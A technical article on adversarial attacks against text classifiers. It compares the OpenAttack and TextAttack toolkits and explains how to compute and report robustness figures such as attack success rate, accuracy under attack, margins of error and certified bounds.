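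Maintenance has been uneven. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, the project had 72 open issues in April 2025 and nobody had updated its code since July 2024. The 2026 release ended that lull, and the documentation now includes worked examples, written in response to users' questions, for translation and summarisation models. The developers still describe the toolkit as "alpha", so a project that needs comparable results over several years should stay on one version or rerun its earlier tests after an upgrade.

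## How OpenAttack is built

TextAttack's four components suit attacks that make small edits one at a time. Zeng and colleagues also wanted to cover attacks that rewrite a whole sentence, and they concluded that one template could hardly fit both. In OpenAttack, developers can write an attack's main procedure in any form. The toolkit supplies the parts that many attacks need, such as tokenizers, synonym dictionaries and a standard way to call the victim model.

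### Why one template did not fit

A word-substitution attack builds its result in steps. In "The plot is thin but the cast is delightful", it can change "delightful" to "agreeable" and leave the other eight words alone, so the search can score that change, keep it and move on to "cast". A paraphrase such as "Although the story is slight, the actors are a joy" rewrites the whole sentence at once, so a search can't rank positions or keep half of the paraphrase. A filter that compares each new word with the old one can't be used either, because the words in the two sentences don't correspond one to one.

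Other attacks fit even less well. An attack that generates text from a vector searches among vectors rather than texts, and a universal trigger has to work on many texts at once.

The case against the template is weaker for paraphrasing. A TextAttack transformation takes a text and returns altered versions, as a paraphraser does. TextAttack's *Generating adversarial examples for NLP models* lists back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, as a way to create extra training data. A paraphrasing attack could use the four components, but the search method would only have to try each paraphrase in turn, and many of the constraints would not apply.

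OpenAttack has 15 attacks, six of which TextAttack lacked when Zeng and colleagues published their paper. Three of the six (SEA, SCPN and GAN) rewrite sentences. The other three are the universal-trigger attack; VIPER, which substitutes lookalike characters; and FD, an early attack that uses gradients to choose replacement words.

### One evaluation, module by module

This code, adapted from an example by Zeng and colleagues, runs PWWS against a BERT sentiment classifier on 20 film-review sentences, with at most 500 queries for each:

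```python
import datasets
import OpenAttack as oa

def to_xy(row):
    return {"x": row["sentence"], "y": int(row["label"] > 0.5)}

data = datasets.load_dataset("sst", split="train[:20]").map(to_xy)
victim = oa.DataManager.loadVictim("BERT.SST")
attacker = oa.attackers.PWWSAttacker()
evaluation = oa.AttackEval(attacker, victim, invoke_limit=500)
evaluation.eval(data, visualize=True)
```

The run passes through all seven of OpenAttack's modules:

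1. DataManager downloads the classifier and any other files the attack needs, such as WordNet's synonyms. Some of these files are large. One set of word vectors takes up 2.3 gigabytes.
2. Victim wraps the classifier, so that every attack can call it in the same way.
3. AttackEval checks that the attack and the classifier support the same language, then hands the sentences to the attack.
4. Attacker contains the PWWS procedure, which decides what to change and when to stop.
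5. TextProcessor splits the sentence into tokens and tags their parts of speech for the attack.
6. AttackAssist supplies possible substitutes for each word. The attack scores them by calling the classifier through Victim, and returns either an altered sentence or nothing.
7. Metric compares the altered sentence with the original. AttackEval adds the running time and the number of queries, and averages the results at the end.

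The Metric module can measure the share of words changed, the number of character edits, similarity in meaning, fluency and grammatical errors. An attack can use these measures as constraints during the search, or a tester can use them to judge the finished texts. AttackEval's list of metrics is empty by default, so the tester has to request them. The run above would report successes, time and queries, but not the quality of the altered sentences.

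OpenAttack's published evaluation code calculates the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of all texts supplied, including those the victim model already misclassifies. TextAttack skips such texts. OpenAttack's result therefore matches the usual definition of attack success rate only if the tester removes them beforehand. Zeng and colleagues did this in their own test, drawing 1,000 sentences that BERT had classified correctly.

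### What the victim model has to provide

A Victim object can have separate methods for labels, scores and gradients, and a developer writes only those that the model supports. OpenAttack's *Attackers API* lists the methods that each attack requires.

| Method | Returns | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| `get_pred` | Predicted label | Required by all; sufficient for SCPN, GAN, VIPER and adding a known trigger |
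| `get_prob` | Score for each label | TextFooler, PWWS, genetic, particle swarm, BERT-Attack, BAE, DeepWordBug, HotFlip, black-box TextBugger |
| `get_grad` | Gradients | FD, white-box TextBugger |

FD also needs the model's embeddings. Each attack has tags for the methods and language it needs, and OpenAttack compares them with the victim model's tags. For example, if a spam filter returns only a label, OpenAttack rules out TextFooler before the run begins.

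SCPN and VIPER need the victim model's predicted labels, even though Zeng and colleagues class them as blind. Both generate altered texts without using the model, but OpenAttack then has to check whether any of those texts changed the model's prediction. OpenAttack's tutorial *Customized Victim Model* uses "blind" differently, to describe a classifier that returns only labels.

HotFlip's place in the table is surprising because Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it to use gradients, and Zeng and colleagues' paper classifies it as a gradient-based attack, but the software lists only labels and scores as HotFlip's requirements. In the paper's test, HotFlip averaged 105 queries per text, although the original method estimates the effect of every edit from one forward and one backward pass. OpenAttack's version probably tries substitutes one by one, so a tester should not treat it as a test of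 the published gradient method.

### Wrapping a rule-based sentiment scorer

Zeng and colleagues show how to attack a model that isn't a neural network. NLTK, a Python library for processing language, includes a sentiment scorer called VADER, which looks up words in a list of rated words and applies rules for features such as negation. It returns a positive score and a negative score, among others, but these are not probabilities for two labels. The wrapper therefore converts them:

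p(positive) = pos / (pos + neg)

With a positive score of 0.3 and a negative score of 0.1, the result is 0.75. The formula fails when VADER finds no positive or negative words, because it then divides zero by zero. The tutorial's later version adds a tiny constant to both scores, and also adds the `get_pred` method. In slightly shortened form:

```python
class VaderVictim(oa.Classifier):
    def __init__(self):
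        self.scorer = SentimentIntensityAnalyzer()

    def get_prob(self, texts):
        rows = []
        for text in texts:
            s = self.scorer.polarity_scores(text)
            p = (s["pos"] + 1e-6) / (s["pos"] + s["neg"] + 2e-6)
            rows.append([1 - p, p])
        return np.array(rows)

    def get_pred(self, texts):
        return self.get_prob(texts).argmax(axis=1)
```

Attacks that need only labels or scores can now run against VADER, but attacks that need gradients cannot. The paper uses the genetic attack as its example, and the tutorial uses PWWS.

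After the conversion, a text without any sentiment words gets 0.5 for each label, and `argmax` breaks the tie by taking the first label, which is negative. If "delightful" is the only word in a review that VADER recognises as positive or negative, the positive score is almost exactly 1, and replacing "delightful" with a synonym missing from VADER's list lowers it to 0.5. The wrapper then labels the review negative, although VADER found nothing negative in it. The attack would count this as a success, even though the wrapper's tie-breaking rule is partly at fault. A developer who wraps a scorer like this could handle ties separately or leave out texts that VADER scores as neutral.

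### Attacks that rewrite the sentence

SEA (semantically equivalent adversaries) paraphrases texts that the victim model classifies correctly and looks for paraphrases that change the prediction. It generalises these into replacement rules, such as changing "movie" to "film". Like a universal trigger, a rule can apply to many texts, but it replaces words instead of adding them.

SCPN, a syntactically controlled paraphrase network, rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern. One of OpenAttack's ten default patterns puts a prepositional phrase first, which could turn "The cast is delightful in this film" into "In this film, the cast is delightful". Two others produce a fragment and a question starting with a word like "why" or "how". These are riskier, since a question about whether or why a film is good doesn't necessarily praise it. SCPN averaged 11 queries per text in Zeng and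 colleagues' test, presumably one for the original sentence and one for each pattern.

The GAN attack is named after generative adversarial networks, a method of training a model to generate realistic data. The attack converts a sentence into a vector, changes the vector slightly and generates a new sentence from it. OpenAttack provides trained generators for only two datasets, SST and SNLI, so a developer testing a spam filter would need to train another.

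Zeng and colleagues ran all three against BERT on SST-2. They measured similarity in meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses to filter its sentences.

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity to original | Queries per text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 12% | 0.90 | 2 | 37.1 |
| SCPN | 68% | 0.56 | 11 | 3.58 |
| GAN | 41% | 0.26 | 2 | 0.60 |

TextFooler's altered texts had an average similarity of 0.87 in the same test, while GAN's averaged 0.26. Many of GAN's sentences probably had little to do with the originals, so BERT's changed predictions may have been correct. Zeng and colleagues found it hard to impose common constraints on such different attacks, so they limited only the number of queries. The success rates for SCPN and GAN are therefore weak evidence about how robust BERT is unless someone checks the altered texts.

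### The universal-trigger attack

OpenAttack's trigger attack separates finding a phrase from using it. The `get_triggers` method takes a victim model and a dataset, runs the gradient search once and returns a list of words. By default, it looks for three words and keeps five candidates at each step of its beam search. The developer then passes the list to `UATAttacker`, which adds the same phrase to every text and checks the predicted label.

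```python
words = oa.attackers.UATAttacker.get_triggers(victim, train_data, tokenizer)
attacker = oa.attackers.UATAttacker(triggers=words)
```

If the developer leaves out the first line and creates the attacker without a list, the attacker uses "the the the", the search's usual starting phrase. The run would still finish and give a success rate, but that rate would not measure how vulnerable the model is to a good trigger.

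In Zeng and colleagues' test, the trigger attack succeeded on 43 percent of the inputs, using two queries and 0.08 seconds per text. Classifying the original and the altered text already takes two queries, so the count must leave out the search for the trigger phrase.

The 43 percent may be more impressive than it looks. A trigger usually pushes predictions towards one label, so it usually can't flip the prediction for a text that already has that label. If the phrase worked in only one direction and about half the sentences had each label, the attack could succeed on at most about half of them. Zeng and colleagues give no breakdown by label, so it isn't clear how close the phrase came to that limit. The earlier results for "comedy comedy blutarsky" covered only negative reviews and an LSTM, so they aren't directly comparable.

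### What the freedom costs

Writing a new attack takes very little code. OpenAttack's *Customized Attack Model* builds one that shuffles the words of a sentence and checks whether the label changed. Its main method, `attack`, receives the victim model, the text and the goal, and returns an altered text or nothing.

OpenAttack doesn't require an attack to preserve meaning. Shuffling words could turn "The film isn't bad, it's good" into "The film isn't good, it's bad", and OpenAttack would count the changed label as a success. TextAttack also lets a user run an attack without constraints, but it treats constraints as a separate component of the attack, and printing the attack object shows which ones are present. In OpenAttack, a reader may have to read the attack's code to find out what it checks.

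The looser design also makes it harder to find out which part of an attack makes it succeed. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether particle swarm optimisation searches better than TextFooler's greedy method. In OpenAttack, both attacks can be set to use the same source of substitutes, but TextFooler also filters candidates by sentence similarity, and the particle swarm attack has no setting for that. The researcher would have to edit one of the attacks to make the comparison fair. In TextAttack, the researcher could change the search method and leave the constraints alone, as Yoo and colleagues did.

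### Running attacks in parallel

Slow attacks gave Zeng and colleagues a practical reason to add parallel processing. With a setting called `num_workers`, AttackEval starts several processes, gives each a copy of the attack and the victim model, and distributes the texts among them. Zeng and colleagues measured the average time per text with one process and with two:

| Attack | One process | Two processes | Speed-up |
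|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 102.44 s | 52.41 s | 1.95 |
| Genetic | 54.11 s | 27.56 s | 1.96 |
| FD | 34.57 s | 28.36 s | 1.22 |
| TextFooler | 5.75 s | 3.25 s | 1.77 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.97 s | 0.62 s | 1.56 |
| GAN | 0.60 s | 2.00 s | 0.30 |

Two processes can at best halve the time, and the two slowest attacks came close to that. At these speeds, a particle swarm run on 1,000 texts would take about 15 hours with two processes instead of 28 with one. Zeng and colleagues did not test more than two processes, so the figures don't show whether eight would finish in a quarter of the time that two take.

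GAN became more than three times slower with a second process. Zeng and colleagues suggest that for attacks that are already fast, running several processes can add more time than it saves. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepWordBug is only slightly slower than GAN with one process, and it still ran faster with two. Something specific to GAN probably caused most of the delay, such as two copies of its generator slowing each other down on the same hardware.

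This comparison excludes SEA and the trigger attack because both learn changes that apply to the whole dataset. Adding a known trigger takes so little time that a second process would hardly speed it up.

### OpenAttack and TextAttack in 2026

Zeng and colleagues named three main advantages over TextAttack in 2021, and only the first clearly remains:

- **Sentence-level attacks.** TextAttack's recipe list still has no SEA, SCPN or GAN, and no universal-trigger attack either. Its back-translation tool can produce paraphrases for training data, but it isn't an attack recipe.
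- **Chinese.** OpenAttack supports English and Chinese, and includes a Chinese BERT model for classifying product reviews. TextAttack now has Chinese recipes too.
- **Parallel runs.** Both toolkits can attack several texts at once. TextAttack spreads them over GPUs, while OpenAttack starts ordinary processes, which may still help someone with many processor cores and no GPU.

Attacks with the same name can also differ between the toolkits. BERT-Attack considers 36 candidates per word by default in OpenAttack and 8 in TextAttack. DeepWordBug changes up to five words in OpenAttack, normally by inserting lookalike characters, while TextAttack's 2020 recipe allowed up to 30 character edits of several kinds. So a developer who tests one classifier with OpenAttack and another with TextAttack can't tell from the success rates which is more robust.

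OpenAttack's latest version is 2.1.1. RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack* (2025) dates the latest of the project's seven releases to September 22, 2021, and counts only 20 code changes between January 2022 and March 2025. In March 2025, 18 issues and eight proposed changes were still open. According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers had last updated the repository in July 2023. TextAttack, by contrast, had a new release in August 2026.

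The age of OpenAttack's code causes practical problems. The tutorial on writing an attack uses `DefaultAttackEval`, but OpenAttack's *AttackEvals API* describes only `AttackEval`, so a user who copies the example may get an error. The toolkit also depends on Hugging Face's model and dataset libraries, which have changed a lot since 2021. TextAttack is the safer choice for word-level and character-level attacks. A developer who needs SCPN or a ready-made trigger search can still use OpenAttack, but will probably need to install library versions from around 2021 in a separate environment.

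## From an attack run to a robustness score

Take a developer who tests a sentiment classifier on 1,000 film reviews, drawn at random from a larger test set. The numbers here are invented. The classifier labels 900 of the reviews correctly, and an attack turns 810 of those 900 into errors. The results are

- accuracy = 900 / 1,000 = 90 percent
- attack success rate = 810 / 900 = 90 percent
- accuracy under attack = (900 − 810) / 1,000 = 9 percent

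The accuracy and the success rate are equal only by coincidence.

### Sampling error

Another 1,000 reviews would give slightly different counts. For a share p calculated from n texts, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin of error for the accuracy under attack is 1.8 percentage points, so the figure for the whole test set is probably between 7 and 11 percent. With 100 reviews instead of 1,000, the margin would be 5.6 points. If a second classifier scored 11 percent on a different sample of 1,000, the developer could not tell which was more robust, because the margin for the difference between the scores, 2.6 points, is larger than the difference itself. Attacking both classifiers on the same reviews gives a more precise comparison.

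The formula fails when the share is close to 0 or 100 percent. Morris and colleagues found a 100 percent success rate for TextFooler on IMDB, but they used a sample of only 100 reviews, and 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 97 percent. The formula also accounts only for variation from the choice of texts. A genetic attack makes random choices too, so its results can vary between runs on the same reviews.

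### Mixing the two denominators

The success rate is a share of the 900 reviews that the classifier got right, while accuracy under attack is a share of all 1,000. Subtracting the success rate from 100 percent gives 10 percent, which is the share of the 900 that survived. This is close to the 9 percent accuracy under attack because the classifier was accurate before the attack.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison when one classifier is less accurate than the other. Suppose a second classifier gets 700 of the reviews right and the attack flips 616 of them. Its attack success rate is 88 percent, which looks better than the first classifier's 90 percent, but its accuracy under attack is 8.4 percent, which is worse than the first classifier's 9 percent.

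Papers do not always make the denominator clear. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), a paper on defences, defines accuracy under attack as accuracy "under specific adversarial attack methods", which could describe either the 9 or the 10 percent. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) reports "attack accuracy", defined as the victim model's accuracy on the adversarial examples, so a low attack accuracy means a strong attack, although the name suggests the opposite. Taken literally, this definition would always give zero, because an adversarial example is a text that the victim model gets wrong.

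A reader who knows a classifier's ordinary accuracy can convert an attack's success rate into accuracy under attack, or the reverse. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, BERT's ordinary accuracy was 90.31 percent and TextFooler's success rate was 90 percent, so BERT's accuracy under attack was about 9 percent.

### What the attack did to the texts

Neither measure shows how much the attack had to change or how many queries it needed. Testers usually add some of these:

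- **Words changed** is the share of words that differ from the original.
- **Similarity** compares the vectors that a sentence encoder produces for the two texts.
- **Fluency** is usually the altered text's perplexity under GPT-2, exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ) ), where n is the number of tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability GPT-2 gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. Lower is more fluent.
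- **Grammar errors** are those that a checker such as LanguageTool finds.
- **Queries and running time** measure the cost of the attack.

The table gives some of Zeng and colleagues' results for BERT on SST-2.

| Attack | Success | Words changed | Similarity | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% | 11% | 0.87 | 621 | 4.6 | 131 |
| PWWS | 78% | 20% | 0.84 | 613 | 2.9 | 125 |
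| BAE | 77% | 68% | 0.82 | 1,147 | 4.3 | 103 |
| HotFlip | 47% | 8% | 0.93 | 333 | 2.7 | 105 |
| VIPER | 27% | not applicable | 0.22 | 347 | 15.8 | 3 |

Some of these figures are misleading on their own. A person can often still read VIPER's lookalike characters, but the sentence encoder doesn't recognise the altered words and gives a similarity of 0.22. VIPER's texts have one of the lowest perplexities in the table despite having by far the most grammar errors. The table has no row for the unaltered sentences, so it's unclear how many of the errors the attacks introduced.

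BAE's figure of 68 percent of words changed is also suspicious, because its average edit distance from the original was only 5.4. TextFooler changed 11 percent of the words and had an average edit distance of 14.1. A likely explanation is that OpenAttack's BAE can insert words. If the toolkit compares the texts position by position, it counts every word after an insertion as changed.

The average percentage of words changed also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose an attack changes three words in a ten-word text and five in a hundred-word text. The average of the two percentages, 30 and 5, is 17.5 percent, but the attack changed 8 of the 110 words, or about 7 percent. Many papers also average only over successful attacks. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest texts can then appear to need fewer changes than a stronger attack that also succeeds on difficult ones.

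The number of queries an attack makes is a poor guide to its running time. When Singh and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on film reviews, GAversary used 92 queries per text and BAE used 59, but GAversary finished in 66 seconds and BAE took 666. This is probably because BAE has to run BERT to propose its substitutes. When the target was BERT, the two attacks took about the same time. Query count matters most to an outsider who pays for each call to a service, while a developer attacking an in-house model cares about time.

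### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Let B(x) be the set of all the texts that an attacker may turn x into, including x itself, and suppose that they all deserve the same label as x. The best possible attacker would find an error if B(x) contained one. The classifier therefore withstands that attacker only if it labels every text in B(x) correctly. A real attack tries some of the texts in B(x) and misses the rest. Any review that would survive the best attacker must also survive this attack, but a review can survive this attack merely because the search missed the right change. It follows that

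accuracy against the best possible attacker ≤ accuracy under attack

The developer's 9 percent is therefore consistent with a true figure anywhere from 0 to 9 percent, leaving sampling error aside. A single valid text that the classifier gets wrong proves that it is vulnerable on that review, but a failed attack proves very little because the search has usually covered only a tiny part of B(x). Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight substitutes for each word and counted the possible versions of IMDB reviews. The median was 10^31 and the maximum was 10^271. An attack that makes 1,000 queries on the median review tests one version in 10^28.

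A greedy search can also stop too early. Suppose two synonym swaps each raise the positive score of a review from 0.90 to 0.91 alone, but lower it to 0.45 together. A search that keeps only changes that lower the score will reject both. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) found this pattern in a neighbouring field, where software infers a program from a few examples and an attacker corrupts some of them. On two sets of tasks that needed two edits, greedy search found no successful attacks, but an exhaustive search of a limited pool of edits and a beam search that kept 32 candidates each found some on both sets. The paper concludes that "a failed greedy attack is weak evidence". An attack can also fail because its filters reject good substitutes, or because the victim model's scores are too extreme to guide the search.

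Running more attacks lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the developer adds an attack that misspells words. It flips 700 of the 900 reviews, including 40 of the 90 that survived the first attack. On its own, this attack would leave accuracy at 20 percent, but only 50 reviews survive both attacks, so the combined figure is 5 percent. Averaging 9 and 20 would give 14.5 percent, a much weaker bound. To calculate the combined figure, a tester has to record which texts survived each attack, not just how many.

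Research on image classifiers has shown that weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image models, uses a combination of attacks called AutoAttack. In a large study, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original publications for almost every defence. The organisers also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, in case developers tune their models to withstand AutoAttack alone. *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers publish optimistic claims that fail under stronger attacks, and attributes this to evaluation practice as well as technical mistakes.

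The inequality depends on every altered text being valid. If 200 of the 810 successful changes had altered a review's meaning, the classifier might still withstand every valid rewording of those 200 reviews. The safe upper bound would then be 29 percent instead of 9 percent.

### A lower bound from certification

Jia and colleagues used a different method, interval bound propagation, to get a lower bound. It checks all permitted substitutions at once. For each word, it takes the embeddings of all the permitted substitutes and finds the smallest box that contains them. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce from anywhere in those boxes. If the correct label scores highest throughout the final range, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

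The method can fail to certify a text that is safe, because the boxes contain points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose a word and its only substitute have the embeddings (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5), and a classifier predicts positive for an embedding (a, b) when 2a − b is above zero. Both words score 0.3, so the prediction never changes. But the box also contains (0.2, 0.5), which scores −0.1, so the method can't certify the text.

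The share of texts that the method certifies is therefore a lower bound, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound for the same set of permitted substitutions. Certification usually needs a model trained for the purpose. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports certified accuracy of 90.7 percent on a Yahoo dataset, but develops its method only for LSTMs and convolutional networks. A tester with an ordinary BERT classifier will normally have only the upper bound.

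### Query budgets

A query budget makes some attacks fail that would have succeeded with more queries. If the search makes the same choices regardless of the budget, raising the budget can add successes but not remove them, so accuracy under attack falls or stays the same. In Guo and colleagues' tests on MR, raising the budget from 50 to 150 queries increased TextFooler's success rate more than fivefold.

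The query budget can also change which attack looks strongest. Yoo and colleagues calculated success rates at a range of budgets and found that the best search method depended on both the budget and the victim model. On SNLI, for example, ranking the words first did not help enough to justify the queries it used. *BufferSearch* (2023) introduces an attack designed to save queries and reports that, under low query caps, the attack found several times as many adversarial examples as TextFooler and PWWS.

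Attacks that are equally strong without a query limit can need very different numbers of queries. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* starts from TextFooler's greedy search, which reduced a victim model's accuracy on IMDB to 13.6 percent with an average of 1,134 queries per review. A version with new rules for ranking and replacing words reduced it to 13.4 percent with an average of 404. Under a limit of 500 queries per review, the original search would probably look much weaker than the new version. To avoid this, a tester can report accuracy under attack at several query limits, including one high enough that further queries make little difference.

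### The same attacks in two toolkits

TextAttack and OpenAttack both have published results for BERT on SST-2, which show how much scores can differ for attacks with the same name. The last column gives the average number of queries in OpenAttack's test.

| Attack | Success, TextAttack | Success, OpenAttack | Queries, OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% | 131 |
| Genetic | 46.5% | 36% | 242 |
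| BAE | 66.6% | 77% | 103 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% | 22 |
| Particle swarm | 91.3% | 82% | 178 |

Both groups used samples of about 1,000 texts, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain any of the gaps. The order of the attacks also changes, since DeepWordBug beats BAE by nearly 15 points in TextAttack but loses to it by 31 in OpenAttack.

The tests differed in several known ways. Each group trained its own BERT classifier, and two copies of BERT trained on the same data can differ in how easily an attack fools them. Zeng and colleagues capped each attack at 500 queries, whereas TextAttack sets no cap by default. The cap probably hindered the genetic and particle swarm attacks, which averaged far more than 500 queries in Morris and colleagues' later test on the same dataset. But it can hardly explain the gap between DeepWordBug's results, since that attack averaged only 22 queries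 in OpenAttack. The tighter limit on edits in OpenAttack's version is a more likely cause.

BAE did better in OpenAttack despite the cap, and looser filters are a plausible reason. TextAttack's recipe required a sentence similarity of about 0.94 for texts of at least 15 words, while the altered texts in OpenAttack's test had an average similarity of 0.82. OpenAttack's version can also insert words. Neither group varied these settings one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Finding out would require running both toolkits against the same copy of BERT, on the same texts and with the same cap.

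### Differences from the original papers

Morris and colleagues also compared TextAttack's results with the figures in the papers that introduced the attacks. These are some of the success rates against BERT:

| Attack and dataset | Original paper | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| BAE, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| BAE, IMDB | 45.9% | 55.6% |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 85.0% | 100% |
| TextFooler, AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |
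| Particle swarm, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| Particle swarm, SST-2 | 91.2% | 91.3% |

They explain some of the differences. For particle swarm optimisation, they merged the three synonym sets the original researchers had used for three datasets, which gave the attack more words to choose from. They expected this to make it "slightly more successful", but the gain on SNLI was 13 points. Their explanation for BAE concerns the word vectors in the LSTM victims, so it doesn't explain the 13-point gap for BERT on MR. TextFooler was stronger than reported on one dataset and weaker on another, so a reader can't correct for the toolkit by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

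A published score for an old classifier is therefore a poor baseline for a new one, unless the developer reruns the same attack on both.

### Scoring a model by the type and degree of change

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, object to summing up a model's robustness in the result of one attack. They argue that researchers designed most attacks to beat other attacks or to break defences, and that testers then pick one by intuition and learn little from the score. They propose to test a model separately against eight types of change:

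- at the level of characters, typos, lookalike characters and spellings that sound the same;
- at the level of words, synonyms, words that fit the context and changes of inflection such as "watch" to "watched";
- at the level of sentences, new sentence structures and irrelevant additions.

They label each type by who would produce it. An attacker would add irrelevant text like "True is not False", an ordinary user would use a synonym, and either could make a typo.

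For each type, they increase the degree of change in steps. For typos from an attacker, the degree is the number of character edits divided by the number of characters. For word-level changes, it is the share of words changed. For whole sentences, it is one minus the similarity between the old and new sentences. They use at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree and calculate two scores. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model gets every version right. The average score is the share of versions the model gets right, averaged over the texts.

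The table shows their results for typo attacks against RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on SST-2. The rule-based attack makes typos without querying the model. The score-based attack first uses the model's scores to find the important words.

| Characters edited | Rule-based, average | Rule-based, worst case | Score-based, average | Score-based, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
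| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 73.5% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 54.4% | 0.1% | 48.0% | 5.8% |
| Final score | 82.7 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 49.8 |

The average and worst-case scores measure different risks. With 5 percent of the characters edited, RoBERTa classified 90.1 percent of the rule-based versions correctly, so an ordinary user with a few typos would rarely have trouble. But it got at least one version wrong for nearly two-thirds of the sentences, so an attacker who could keep trying would usually succeed.

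The score-based attack did more damage on average, but the rule-based attack gave much lower worst-case scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that concentrating on the important words limits the score-based search. The 66.3 percent is a loose upper bound, because the rule-based attack used less information about the model and still lowered the figure to 35.5 percent by trying a wider range of changes.

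To get the final score, Chen and colleagues start with the result θ₁ for the highest degree and work down to the lowest:

V₁ = θ₁, then Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

With β = 0.5, the result for 5 percent gets half the weight, the result for 10 percent gets a quarter, and so on. For the rule-based worst case, this gives 0.5 × 35.5 + 0.25 × 13.5 + 0.125 × 2.1, plus a little from the higher degrees, for a total of 21.4. In their formula, a smaller β puts less emphasis on heavily altered texts, although they say it puts more. With β = 0.1, the lowest degree would get 90 percent of the weight.

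They favour low degrees because small changes are more likely to be valid. This works well for typos, where their annotators judged 96 percent of the successful examples valid at a degree of 5 percent and only 6 percent at 50 percent. But for synonyms, only 44 percent were valid even at the lowest degree, so the weighting doesn't solve the problem there. The degrees also aren't comparable across types of change, since editing a tenth of the characters can damage far more than a tenth of the words.

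The separate scores are still more useful than one number. RoBERTa's final score in the rule-based worst case ranged from 16.7 for lookalike characters to 88.2 for changes of inflection, so a developer who tested only one of these would have thought the model either very fragile or robust. The larger version of RoBERTa did better on every type of change, which is easier to interpret than a higher score under a single attack.

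### What to report

The right test depends on its purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts a spam detector that an attacker cannot access directly with a self-driving car's vision system, where the aim is to measure worst-case robustness. A query cap may be realistic for the spam detector but would only weaken a test of the worst case. For another researcher to compare a score with their own, a tester should state:

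- the attacker's assumed access, permitted changes and query budget;
- the exact victim model, including any spell-checker or other step in front of it;
- the dataset, how many texts the tester drew and how, and whether they removed misclassified texts beforehand;
- the three counts behind the percentages: texts tested, texts classified correctly and texts flipped;
- the toolkit, its version, the recipe and all its settings, with the random seed if the attack uses one;
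- the companion measures, and whether the averages include failed attacks;
- who checked the altered texts for validity, how many they checked and how many passed.

When a study uses more than one toolkit, readers need to know which one produced each result. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* used both OpenAttack and TextAttack to run its attacks. Its description of the setup also mentions five attacks but lists only four.

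The developer in the invented example could report the main result in two sentences: "On 1,000 randomly drawn test reviews, the classifier classified 900 correctly, and TextFooler (TextAttack 0.3.11, default settings, no query cap) caused it to misclassify 810 of those. Accuracy under attack was 9 percent, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, and nobody has checked the altered reviews for validity."

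## Whether the altered text still deserves its original label

A film review in the MR dataset praises the filmmakers for delivering "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success. Most readers would probably call the new review negative too, so BERT may have been right both times. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) reports many such changes of meaning in the output of two well-known attacks.

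When an attack changes a text's correct label, counting it as a success lowers accuracy under attack without revealing any fault in the classifier. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2019 that a text altered in this way does not serve its purpose, and noted that few of the attacks they surveyed took this into account.

An altered text is valid if its original label is still correct, whether or not its meaning has changed. Changing "The cast is dreadful" to "The music is dreadful" changes the meaning, but the review is still negative. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier sorts passages into modern and early modern English, so changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. Most attacks still check for similar meaning, because a program can estimate it for any pair of texts. This assumes that the label stays the same when the meaning is similar.

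### How a similarity check works

A search may try hundreds of candidate texts, so nobody can ask a person about each one. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives cost and inefficiency as the reasons for using automatic measures instead. The usual one is the cosine similarity between the vectors u and v that a sentence encoder produces for the original and the altered text:

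cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The attack rejects the candidate if the result is below a threshold. Suppose an encoder produces vectors with only three numbers, where the first two mostly reflect the subject and wording and the third reflects the sentiment. These vectors are invented:

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| The cast is delightful (original) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.15) | 1 |
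| The cast is dreadful | (0.8, 0.6, −0.15) | 0.96 |
| The actors are a joy | (0.4, 0.8, 0.15) | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.936, the check accepts the text that reverses the review and rejects the paraphrase that preserves it. Real encoders are prone to the same mistake. Replacing one word leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so most of the vector barely changes. Encoders also learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "delightful" and "dreadful" appear in much the same ones. Adding or removing a "not" changes the wording just as little.

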